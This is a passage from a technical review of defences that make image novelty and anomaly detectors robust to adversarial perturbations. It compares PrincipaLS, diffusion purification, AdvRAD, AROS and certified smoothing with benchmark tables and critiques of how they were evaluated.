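Lo and colleagues tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), products and materials with manufacturing defects (MVTec-AD) and surveillance video (ShanghaiTech). They resized everything to 32 × 32 pixels, which suits digits but can erase small defects such as a scratch on a factory part. For the first three datasets, they treated each class in turn as the known class, made novel images half of each test set, and averaged the results over these runs.

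The main attack was PGD on the reconstruction error, with both known and novel images altered. It ran for only five steps. Each cell below gives the AUROC on clean images and then under this attack:

| Dataset | Budget | No defence | Adversarial training | SOAP | APAE | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25/255 | 0.964 / 0.051 | 0.961 / 0.357 | 0.940 / 0.504 | 0.925 / 0.104 | 0.973 / 0.706 |
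| Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 0.892 / 0.088 | 0.890 / 0.368 | 0.876 / 0.475 | 0.861 / 0.174 | 0.909 / 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.550 / 0.034 | 0.546 / 0.145 | 0.546 / 0.131 | 0.552 / 0.097 | 0.577 / 0.246 |
| MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.667 / 0.032 | 0.655 / 0.053 | 0.540 / 0.092 | 0.621 / 0.058 | 0.638 / 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech | 8/255 | 0.523 / 0.034 | 0.527 / 0.168 | 0.432 / 0.002 | 0.510 / 0.048 | 0.498 / 0.223 |

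PrincipaLS had the highest score under attack on every dataset, but it stayed above 0.5 only on the digits and the clothing. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.246, which is seven times the undefended detector's score under attack but still worse than guessing. The undefended detector was already weak on CIFAR-10, scoring only 0.550 on clean photographs. With cars as the known class it scored 0.311, so it tended to rank cars as more novel than other images even without an attack.

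PrincipaLS improved performance on clean data for the first three datasets, but the defended detector scored 0.029 below the undefended one on MVTec-AD and 0.025 below it on ShanghaiTech. Lo and colleagues write more generally that PrincipaLS improves performance on clean data.

SOAP's results vary the most across datasets. It came second on the digits and clothing datasets, fell slightly behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and did worse than no defence on the surveillance video, both with and without an attack. The attack formula covers the encoder and decoder but does not show whether the attacker also computed gradients through the test-time corrections of SOAP and APAE. If not, the attack only partly accounted for these two defences, and their figures may overstate their robustness.

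The defences mostly ranked in the same order under the other attacks. One of these attacks changes only a one-pixel frame around the image, by up to 160/255 on MNIST, and could be carried out physically with a printed border. Under this attack, the AUROC on digits was 0.014 without a defence and 0.636 with PrincipaLS. SOAP did better than PrincipaLS against it on MVTec-AD (0.456 versus 0.164) and ShanghaiTech (0.181 versus 0.051). Attacks prepared on a different detector did less damage. On MVTec-AD, PrincipaLS scored 0.542 against them, below the undefended detector's 0.595.

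PrincipaLS works with any detector built on an auto-encoder. Lo and colleagues tried it on seven, including versions trained with extra networks that judge how realistic the copies look:

| Dataset | Seven detectors under PGD, no defence | The same seven with PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.051 to 0.295 | 0.599 to 0.741 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.088 to 0.438 | 0.599 to 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.027 to 0.141 | 0.242 to 0.252 |

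The defence beat the six others in all 21 combinations. The narrow range on CIFAR-10 suggests that the choice of detector hardly matters once the code is reduced to eight numbers.

For MNIST, Lo and colleagues also report errors at a fixed threshold. When the detector with PrincipaLS judges 95% of one group correctly, it misjudges 17% of the other group on clean images and 80% under attack. With adversarial training alone, the error under attack is 91%. Although the AUROC of 0.706 is about double that of adversarial training, an engineer who needs a low error rate on one of the two groups would gain much less from PrincipaLS than the AUROC suggests.

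### A defended detector can be easier to fool

The picture changes when the attacker controls only one group of images. Lo and colleagues ran these attacks separately:

| Dataset | Defence | AUROC, only known images attacked | AUROC, only novel images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0.167 | 0.939 |
| MNIST | adversarial training | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| MNIST | PrincipaLS | 0.905 | 0.881 |
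| Fashion-MNIST | none | 0.284 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial training | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PrincipaLS | 0.786 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.111 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 0.309 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-10 | PrincipaLS | 0.399 | 0.407 |

On digits, an attacker who can alter only novel images does more damage to the defended detector than to the undefended one. Adversarial training lowers the AUROC in this test from 0.939 to 0.753, and PrincipaLS recovers about two thirds of that loss. Lo and colleagues attribute the harm to training only on attacked images of the known class. The network learns to copy distorted images of the known class well, and may also become better at copying altered novel ones.

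According to Lo and colleagues, APAE's developers hold that adversarial training does not apply to novelty detection, and they tested only attacks on novel inputs. Lo and colleagues reply that engineers can train a detector on attacked known images, and that this helps greatly when both known and novel images are attacked. The table supports both sides. An operator worried about false alarms should prefer the defended detector, but one worried only about missing novel inputs would do better on these digits with no defence, at least judged by AUROC.

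### Where the protection comes from

Lo and colleagues added the parts of PrincipaLS one at a time. The figures are AUROCs under PGD on both groups:

| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.145 |
| With the list stage | 0.566 | 0.499 | 0.215 |
| With the list stage and a denoising layer | 0.582 | 0.505 | 0.215 |
| With the list and map stages (PrincipaLS) | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 |

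Keeping less of the code mostly gave more protection, with hardly any loss of performance on clean digits. The AUROC under attack was 0.706 with one learned direction, 0.621 with four and 0.557 with 64, while the clean AUROC stayed between 0.971 and 0.975. An intermediate number of maps worked best. Under attack, eight maps gave 0.706 and twelve gave 0.667, but a single map gave only 0.549 and lowered the clean AUROC to 0.937, because one map cannot describe the different ways people write the same digit.

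Performance under attack also depends heavily on the known class. With 1 as the known digit, PrincipaLS kept an AUROC of 0.991 under attack, but with 8 the AUROC fell to 0.443. Almost everyone writes a 1 as a single stroke, so a detector for it can discard nearly everything else.

### Feature denoising

The denoising layer in the table above comes from work on classifiers. It applies non-local means to the network's internal values instead of to the pixels, so random disturbances partly cancel out while patterns that occur in several places survive.

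The layer barely improved robustness beyond adversarial training alone when placed before a one-class detector's decoder. AUROC under PGD rose from 0.357 to 0.366 on MNIST, from 0.145 to 0.147 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.168 to 0.189 on ShanghaiTech. Averaging similar locations preserves most of the code's detail, so an attacker has far more freedom to manipulate it than with eight numbers.

Shao and colleagues brought denoising layers to open-set recognition in 2020. Their later version, OSAD (2022), combines the layers with adversarial training and a decoder that learns to rebuild the clean image from the attacked one. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, attacked it with 1,000 steps of PGD, and its AUROC fell well below 0.5:

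| Known classes | Defence | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | AUROC under attack, digits left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 0.805 | 0.199 | 0.172 |
| CIFAR-10 | OSAD | 0.827 | 0.242 | 0.199 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 0.700 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| CIFAR-100 | OSAD | 0.615 | 0.199 | 0.113 |

The first two AUROC columns average over eight sets of novel images, one of which consists of handwritten digits. On the digits, OSAD keeps an AUROC of 0.544 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 0.803 with CIFAR-100. The last column excludes the digits, leaving seven sets of photographs, on which OSAD's lead shrinks to 0.027 for CIFAR-10 and disappears for CIFAR-100. White digits on a black background are easy to tell from photographs, so they are a poor guide to whether the layers help with novel objects.

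The 0.544 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported for OSAD may be this measurement on digits, since several researchers worked on both papers. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, OSAD's AUROC on the other sets was between 0.172 and 0.257.

### Speed

Lo and colleagues timed the defences on CIFAR-10 images with a single graphics card:

| Defence | Images per second | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
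| None | 18,000 | – |
| PrincipaLS | 15,600 | −13% |
| Feature denoising | 6,800 | −62% |
| APAE | 4,000 | −78% |
| SOAP | 3,100 | −82% |

SOAP and APAE are slow because they repeat a gradient calculation several times for each image, whereas PrincipaLS needs only a few multiplications. Even 3,100 images a second would be enough for a camera at an entrance. The delay matters more for large images or many video streams, where each pass through the network takes longer and SOAP makes the total almost six times as long. The percentages also depend on the detector. This one has a small, four-layer encoder, and in a larger network the multiplications in PrincipaLS would take a smaller share of the time.

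### The adaptive attacks on PrincipaLS

All the operations in PrincipaLS have usable gradients at test time, so ordinary PGD already differentiates through the defence. The benchmark AUROCs for PrincipaLS were therefore measured against an adaptive attack in this basic sense.

Lo and colleagues built two further attacks that add a term to the usual objective:

attack A: L = y · ‖A(x) − x‖ − λ · ‖z′ − z‖

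attack B: L = y · ‖A(x) − x‖ + λ · ‖z′ − z′₀‖

As before, y is +1 for a known image and −1 for a novel one. Attack A keeps the code similar before and after cleaning, to find changes that PrincipaLS does not remove. Attack B pushes the cleaned code z′ away from z′₀, the cleaned code of the unaltered image. λ is the weight of the extra term.

Both attacks became weaker as λ grew. This result is too weak to support Lo and colleagues' conclusion that a stronger attack is hard to find, even with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker succeeds by changing the reconstruction error, and plain PGD already follows the gradient of that error through every step of the cleaning. An added term can only divert part of the budget to another objective. In attack B, the term may even work against the attacker, because a novel image needs a code that decodes into a good copy, and moving away from the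 original code does not obviously produce one. Tramèr and colleagues warn against objectives of this kind, which can rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

More informative tests would use many more steps, random restarts and other optimisers. Lo and colleagues varied the number of steps and saw no clear gain. They also checked for the warning signs of hidden gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues, and found none of those they tested. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, white-box attacks beat transferred ones, and with no limit on the change to the input, the AUROC fell to zero on all five datasets. These checks make it unlikely that hidden gradients explain the results.

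One of their side experiments shows how large the effect of a poor gradient can be. They compared PrincipaLS with a detector that replaces each list in the code with the nearest entry from a fixed collection. That step has no usable gradient, so they trained a small network to imitate it and attacked through the imitation. For a fair comparison, they attacked PrincipaLS through an imitation too:

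| Detector and attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest entry, through an imitation | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.248 |
| PrincipaLS, through an imitation | 0.816 | 0.755 | 0.325 |
| PrincipaLS, with exact gradients | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 |

The same defence scores 0.08 to 0.14 higher in AUROC when the attacker's gradients are only approximate. The choice of attack objective can make a larger difference. With adversarial training on MNIST, AUROC is 0.863 under the weaker attack, which compares the copy with the unaltered original, and 0.357 under the standard attack.

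### Independent re-tests

Two papers with overlapping teams attacked PrincipaLS and APAE again while testing detectors of their own. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei and colleagues used PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random restarts, and AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that needs no tuning. Their budgets match those of Lo and colleagues on two of the datasets:

| Defence and dataset | Budget | PGD, 5 steps (Lo and colleagues) | PGD, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack |
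|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.202 |
| PrincipaLS, MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.243 | 0.240 | 0.126 |
| APAE, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| APAE, MVTec-AD | 2/255 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

The extra attack steps changed little for PrincipaLS, which supports the original measurements. AutoAttack found a stronger attack, which halved the AUROC on MVTec-AD. On Fashion-MNIST, the longer PGD attack reduced PrincipaLS's AUROC to 0.608 with a budget of 8/255, about the level Lo and colleagues reached with twice that budget. APAE lost all its protection on CIFAR-10.

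PrincipaLS did no better on medical images. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, its AUROC was 0.178 on brain scans, 0.162 on head CT images and 0.091 on images from Covid-19 patients.

In *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Even at that budget, PrincipaLS scored 0.332, ranking attacked photographs worse than guessing would, and APAE scored 0.022.

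Almost all the clean scores for both defences in these two papers match those of Lo and colleagues to the last digit, so the researchers may have copied them instead of measuring them again. Both papers also propose a competing detector, which is a reason to be cautious about their comparisons with PrincipaLS. This matters less for the attacks, because an altered image that fools a detector is evidence of a weakness whoever finds it.

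### When there is more than one known class

PrincipaLS depends on the detector needing to store little information, but most classifiers have many classes. Lo and colleagues tested detectors with two digits, 0 and 2, as the known classes. Without a defence, the AUROC fell from 0.926 on clean images to 0.051 under PGD. Adversarial training raised it only to 0.052, and PrincipaLS raised it to 0.412. That was lower than PrincipaLS achieved under attack when the only known class was 0 (0.912) or 2 (0.469).

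With all ten CIFAR-10 classes known, Mirzaei and colleagues measured these AUROCs for PrincipaLS:

| Novel images | Clean | PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.548 | 0.146 |
| House numbers | 0.721 | 0.236 |
| Clothing | 0.783 | 0.385 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.825 | 0.427 |

Engineers could instead train one PrincipaLS detector for each class and use the one for the class the classifier predicts. Each detector would then need to represent only one class. But a joint attack would need to get past only the detector for the attacker's chosen wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence with this layout by targeting one class at a time, though neither group tested PrincipaLS with it.

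## Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noisy images into clean ones in many small steps. To use one as a defence, engineers add noise to the incoming image to try to mask the attacker's change, then have the model remove the noise. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022 to protect classifiers. When placed in front of a novelty detector, DiffPure can make novel images look familiar, as a denoising auto-encoder can.

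### Adding noise and removing it

The noising step mixes the image x with random Gaussian noise n, which has a standard deviation of 1:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n

Here t is the number of noising steps. As t grows, a_t falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades and the noise increases. The formula gives the noised image for any t in a single calculation.

To train the model, engineers show it noisy images along with t and penalise the squared error of its guess at the noise. Its guess also gives an estimate of the clean image:

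estimate = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · guessed noise) / √a_t

With heavy noise, this first estimate is a blurred average of many possible images, so the model moves only to a slightly less noisy image, makes a new estimate, and repeats until no noise is left. The original procedure, DDPM, adds a little fresh noise at every step. A faster variant, DDIM, adds none and can skip steps.

### What a given amount of noise hides

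*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a common schedule of 1,000 steps, in which the noise variance grows from 0.012 after 30 steps to 0.606 after 300. DiffPure uses 100 steps on CIFAR-10, which gives a_t ≈ 0.90. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, so an attack budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063 on that scale. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.40 to 0.463, the noising step scales it to 0.438 instead of 0.379 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is too much for anyone to detect the attack from that pixel alone.

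Across the whole image, the attack is much easier to recognise, because it covers 3,072 values (1,024 pixels in three colours). The next table compares the L2 size of three invented patterns with the noise, after allowing for the fading of the image:

| Pattern in a 32 × 32 image | L2 size | Size relative to noise, 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object covering a quarter of the image, values differ by 0.8 | 22.2 | 205 | 65 | 18 |
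| Attack changing every value by 0.063 | 3.5 | 32 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Scratch of 20 pixels, values differ by 0.3 | 2.3 | 21 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

Someone who knew the pattern could tell an image with it from one without it almost every time at a ratio of 10, 92% of the time at 2.8, and about 83% of the time at 1.9. So 100 steps do not erase the attack, and the defence depends on the model leaving it out when it rebuilds the image. After 300 steps the noise partly hides the attack but leaves the object clear, which suits a classifier. But the noise hides the scratch even more than the attack, so a higher noise level does not help a detector that has to find scratches.

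*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar criticism of DiffPure. DiffPure relies on noise making attacked and clean images look alike, but they often still differ noticeably, and enough noise to remove the difference can destroy the image's overall structure. In the paper's tests, more noising steps steadily raised accuracy under attack and lowered it on clean images. The proposed defence trains the diffusion model on noisy attacked images, with the clean image as the target. The paper reports that this raises accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.4 percentage points over DiffPure, with similar clean accuracy.

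### DiffPure under stronger attacks

DiffPure's reported accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images has fallen as attacks have improved. Its accuracy on clean images is about 90%. All the figures below are for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, treating the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.4% | Li and colleagues |
| AutoAttack with the original gradient method | 70.6% | Nie and colleagues |
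| PGD with averaging, original gradient method | 74.4% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack with better gradients | 63.6% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with averaging, better gradients | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with averaging, full gradients | 45.8% | Li and colleagues |

"Averaging" means expectation over transformation, the method for attacking random defences. Nie and colleagues also reported 71.3%, probably for a different classifier.

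The main obstacle for attackers was computer memory. Ordinary gradient calculations store the intermediate values of every denoising step, and DiffPure has dozens of steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards, but the accuracy of its gradients depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. Li and colleagues recomputed the intermediate values when they needed them, which takes longer but gives the gradient of the full process. They used 200 attack steps with 20 random draws per step. Doubling the draws gave 45.6% and doubling the steps gave 46.2%, so more of the same computation no longer helped the attacker.

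Other purifiers lost even more in Lee and Kim's tests. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, and ADP, which uses a related kind of model, fell from 66.9% to 33.5%. DISCO, which does not use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to 0%. AutoAttack did more damage than PGD to PrincipaLS but less to DiffPure, so a tester should run both.

### How much of the protection is randomness

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) cite a still lower figure for DiffPure, 16.8%, from a test that fixed the random noise, so the attacker knew exactly which noise the defender would add. A real system can keep its noise secret, so 16.8% understates DiffPure's robustness against most attackers. The gap of about 29 percentage points between this figure and 45.8% roughly measures how much randomness helps by making good attacks harder to find. According to Liu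 and Wei, averaging over random draws does not remove this effect.

The same study also found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals, contrary to the natural explanation that it moves them back. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. With DDIM it rose to 2.81. A measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.965 to 0.796 with DDPM. These distances help explain why BPDA, which assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same image, is a weak attack on DiffPure.

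Most of the movement in a purified image comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei purified the same image repeatedly, the results lay an average of 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the noise and purified different images from a small neighbourhood, the neighbourhood shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The amount of shrinkage predicted how much robustness remained with the noise fixed.

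For a novelty detector, compression helps only if the detector still classifies the purified images correctly. If a purifier moves a novel image and all its neighbours into a known class, the detector's verdict will be stable but wrong. The purifier's noise could also make an unattacked image's novelty score vary between runs. Averaging the score over several runs would reduce this variation but take longer.

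### Using more noise

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argue in *NADD* that earlier purifiers use too little noise because their designers feared "purification error", in which the model rebuilds a noisy image as a member of another class. NADD adds more noise before and during denoising, and corrects the image along the way so that the result falls within a ring around the input. The ring's outer limit preserves the content, while its inner limit keeps the result from staying too close to the attacked image, which probably lies near the boundary with the wrong class.

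On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, about two percentage points above the previous best. Their method purified one image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for the slowest method they timed. It was therefore about 43 times faster than the slowest method, although the paper reports 47 times.

The reported accuracies need to be checked with other attacks, because tests with AutoAttack greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues write that NADD does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they also conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading white-box attacks. Liu and Wei's results suggest testing NADD with fixed noise to separate this effect from the robustness that purification itself provides.

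The outer limit of the ring could help novelty detection because it restricts how far the purifier can move a novel image. But NADD's main results are for classification, and a tight limit would also leave more of an attack in place.

### A purifier in front of a detector

Mirzaei and Mathis object to diffusion purification for novelty detection because a model trained on known classes tends to shift novel images towards those classes as it removes the noise.

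Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, measured this effect by placing DiffPure in front of CFA, a detector that looks for defects in factory products. CFA compares features of a photograph with those of normal products. The attacker raised the scores of normal products and lowered those of defective ones, at a budget of 2/255. The table gives average AUROCs for two collections, MVTec-AD with 15 kinds of product or material and BTAD with three:

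| Noising steps | MVTec-AD, clean | MVTec-AD, attacked | BTAD, clean | BTAD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.943 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 | 0.932 | 0.418 |
| 25 | 0.896 | 0.424 | 0.921 | 0.685 |
| 50 | 0.853 | 0.503 | 0.912 | 0.728 |
| 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 | 0.898 | 0.746 |
| 200 | 0.683 | 0.500 | 0.864 | 0.729 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.496 | 0.777 | 0.616 |

On MVTec-AD, the setting that performs best under attack is barely better than guessing and lowers clean AUROC by about 0.2. Beyond 100 steps, AUROC falls both under attack and on clean images. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the purifier removed a coloured stain from leather along with the attack.

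The severity of the conflict depends on the product. The purifier worked well for bottles, with an AUROC of 0.985 on clean photographs and 0.956 under attack after 100 steps. For toothbrushes, the clean AUROC fell to 0.364 after 300 steps. Defects in bottles may be larger and so survive the noise.

### Using the purifier as the detector

AdvRAD, the detector that Cao and colleagues propose instead, turns the loss of defects into an advantage. It compares the input with its purified copy, so a defect that the model repairs produces a large reconstruction error. The diffusion model learns only from normal products of one kind. For each photograph, AdvRAD then works as follows:

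1. It adds noise equivalent to 100 of 1,000 steps.
2. It estimates the clean image in one step.
3. It computes the squared difference between input and copy at full, half, quarter and eighth size, averages the four error maps and smooths the result.
4. It subtracts the average error map of normal training images and takes the largest remaining difference as the novelty score.

The subtraction prevents parts that the model always copies badly, such as sharp edges, from causing false alarms. Because the score is a maximum, one small defect can cause a rejection.

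AdvRAD's average AUROC on MVTec-AD was 0.939 on clean photographs and 0.811 under attack. On BTAD it was 0.932 and 0.878. However, the combination of DiffPure and CFA, with its best setting for each product, scored higher than AdvRAD under attack on cables (0.634 against 0.389), pills (0.444 against 0.390) and transistors (0.774 against 0.745).

PrincipaLS scored 0.464 on clean MVTec-AD photographs and 0.160 under attack in the same tests. Both figures are lower than those Lo and colleagues reported at the same budget, but Cao and colleagues used 256 × 256 pixel photographs instead of 32 × 32.

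An earlier diffusion detector, AnoDDPM, also uses reconstruction error but adds simplex noise, which varies smoothly across the image. With one-step denoising, it scored 0.832 on clean photographs and 0.353 under attack. Giving it AdvRAD's scoring method lowered its score under attack to 0.231. AdvRAD's robustness therefore depends on more than reconstruction with a diffusion model, and the type of noise seems to matter a great deal.

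Since AdvRAD is random, an adaptive attacker should average over its noise. Cao and colleagues tried this with 20 draws per step on ViSA, a collection of twelve products. The average AUROC fell from 0.813 to 0.739, with much larger drops for cashews (0.724 to 0.512) and candles (0.633 to 0.462). The MVTec-AD figure of 0.811 comes from an attack without averaging, so it may be too high.

### The comparison with AROS

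Mirzaei and Mathis support their objection by comparing AdvRAD with AROS, a detector of their own that relies on special training instead of purification. They attacked both known and novel images with 1,000 steps of PGD, at 8/255 on the CIFAR collections and 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Known classes | Novel images | AdvRAD, clean | AdvRAD, attacked | AROS, clean | AROS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
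| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.610 | 0.490 | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.685 | 0.527 | 0.930 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.906 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.494 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.601 | 0.520 | 0.815 | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.548 | 0.502 | 0.743 | 0.681 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.577 | 0.510 | 0.783 | 0.692 |
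| ImageNet | Plants and animals | 0.624 | 0.565 | 0.846 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.585 | 0.509 | 0.794 | 0.690 |

AROS is clearly better than AdvRAD in every row, because AdvRAD is poor at detecting novel objects in these collections even without an attack. On average, AROS leads by 0.22 on clean images and by 0.23 under attack, and both detectors lose about 0.09 when attacked.

The comparison also does not test the objection, because AdvRAD, unlike DiffPure combined with CFA, benefits when the purifier changes novel images. If AdvRAD's diffusion model had turned novel objects into known ones, the reconstruction error should have been large and the clean AUROC high. The low clean AUROC suggests that the model reconstructed novel objects about as well as known ones. That fits the noise example, in which a large object remains clear after 100 steps while a scratch fades much sooner.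 Alternatively, the score may work poorly on varied photographs because it was designed for one type of product at a time.

AdvRAD's 0.811 on MVTec-AD is not comparable with AROS's 0.801 on CIFAR-10. AdvRAD was tested on finding small defects in one product, with an attack budget of 2/255, and AROS on finding new kinds of object among ten known classes, with a budget of 8/255. For novel objects, a fair test of the objection would place the same purifier in front of an ordinary detector and measure how many clean novel images the detector then accepts.

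### Guarantees from noise and denoising

Unlike a test with particular attacks, randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for every change within a certain distance. It replaces a classifier F with its average answer over many noisy copies of the image:

G(x) = average of F(x + noise)

If the smoothed classifier G gives one class a probability p above 0.5, that class stays in first place for every change with an L2 size below

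R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32 and a probability of 0.60 gives only 0.06. By comparison, a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of 1.74.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) describes denoised smoothing as adding noise to an image, denoising it with a ready-made diffusion model and passing the result to the classifier. The denoising step is there because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. To match the noise to the model, engineers choose the diffusion step t at which (1 − a_t)/a_t equals σ², the variance of the added noise.

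Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extend the guarantee to novelty detection. They denoise in a single step because, with repeated steps, the denoiser would fill in missing content and in effect decide the class.

#### Limiting confidence on novel images

Franco and colleagues prove an upper limit on how high an attacker can raise the largest class probability of a novel image. For every change smaller than R,

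largest probability after the change ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

The limit requires p to be above 0.5. With σ = 0.25, it gives:

| Probability before the attack | Radius R | Highest possible probability within R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.006 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.096 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.131 | no useful limit |

If the detector accepts only images with a smoothed probability above 0.90, a novel image that starts at 0.60 must be changed by at least 0.063 to be accepted. From about 0.66 upwards, the formula exceeds 1 and gives no useful bound. The theorem also excludes novel images that start below 0.5, which are the easiest to reject, but its proof covers them by showing that the smoothed probability can rise by at most 0.80 · r/σ over any distance r. An image that starts at 0.30 can therefore reach at most 0.62 at a distance of 0.1.

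This guarantee concerns novel images that the detector mistakes for familiar ones. For a known image, smoothing guarantees that the class stays the same, but its probability could still fall below the detector's threshold and cause a false alarm.

The full system, DISTRO, adds a second network that estimates the probability q that the image belongs to the known classes at all. It combines q with the main classifier's probability c for a class:

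final probability = c · q + (1 − q)/K

With K = 10 known classes, c = 0.95 and q = 0.2, the final probability is 0.27. Raising c to 1 increases this probability only to 0.28, so an attacker has to fool the second network too. That network has its own guarantee for L∞ changes, based on calculating the lowest and highest values its neurons could take for any image within the budget.

Franco and colleagues report that the average of all their detection measures rose by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 relative to earlier methods. An engineer cannot work out from this average how many novel images the system is certain to reject at a given radius.

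Two of the measures bound the worst-case AUROC, which is the AUROC when the attacker changes every novel image as effectively as possible. An actual attack gives an upper bound, because it may miss the most effective change, and the mathematical limit gives a lower bound. If the attack gives 0.80 and the limit gives 0.50, the worst-case AUROC is between those values.

These guarantees apply to the smoothed system, not to the original classifier. Engineers estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantees hold only with high probability, and certifying a larger radius requires more copies.

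#### Certifying both kinds of error

Cao and colleagues smooth AdvRAD's novelty score instead of class probabilities, which lets them guarantee both rejections and acceptances. If the score exceeds the threshold for a share p > 0.5 of the noisy copies, they guarantee rejection under every change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so an attack within that radius cannot make a novel input pass as familiar. If the score stays below the threshold for such a share, they guarantee acceptance within the corresponding radius, which prevents an attack from making a familiar input look novel.

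The theorem refers to the average score, but the argument supports only a majority vote. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and 60% of the copies score 0.51 while the rest score 0. Most copies would be rejected, yet the average score is only 0.31. A majority vote avoids this problem.

The table gives the AUROCs that Cao and colleagues certify for four products in MVTec-AD:

| Product | Noise σ | No change | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
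|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.124 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| Wood | 0.125 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.792 | 0.667 |

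A zero means the method could not prove any result robust at that radius, not that an attack succeeded. With σ = 0.125, a radius of 0.2 requires about 94.5% of all possible noisy copies to be classified the same way. If the test used only 100 copies, even identical results for all of them would not prove this with 99.9% confidence, which may explain the zeros. More noise extends the radius but can also hide the defect, as it does for bottles.

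The certified changes are very small for photographs of this size. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so an L2 change of 0.2, the largest certified radius, alters each value by about a ninth of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly. The L∞ attack at 2/255 used against AdvRAD in the other tests can have an L2 size of about 3.5, more than 17 times that radius.

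## Changing the detector instead of the image

Engineers can also make the detector itself harder to fool by adjusting its settings or training it differently. Adjusting the settings mostly trades one kind of error for another. Training can bring much larger gains. One retrained detector, AROS, kept an AUROC of about 0.8 in a test where the AUROC of ordinary detectors fell close to zero.

### The number and size of the boxes

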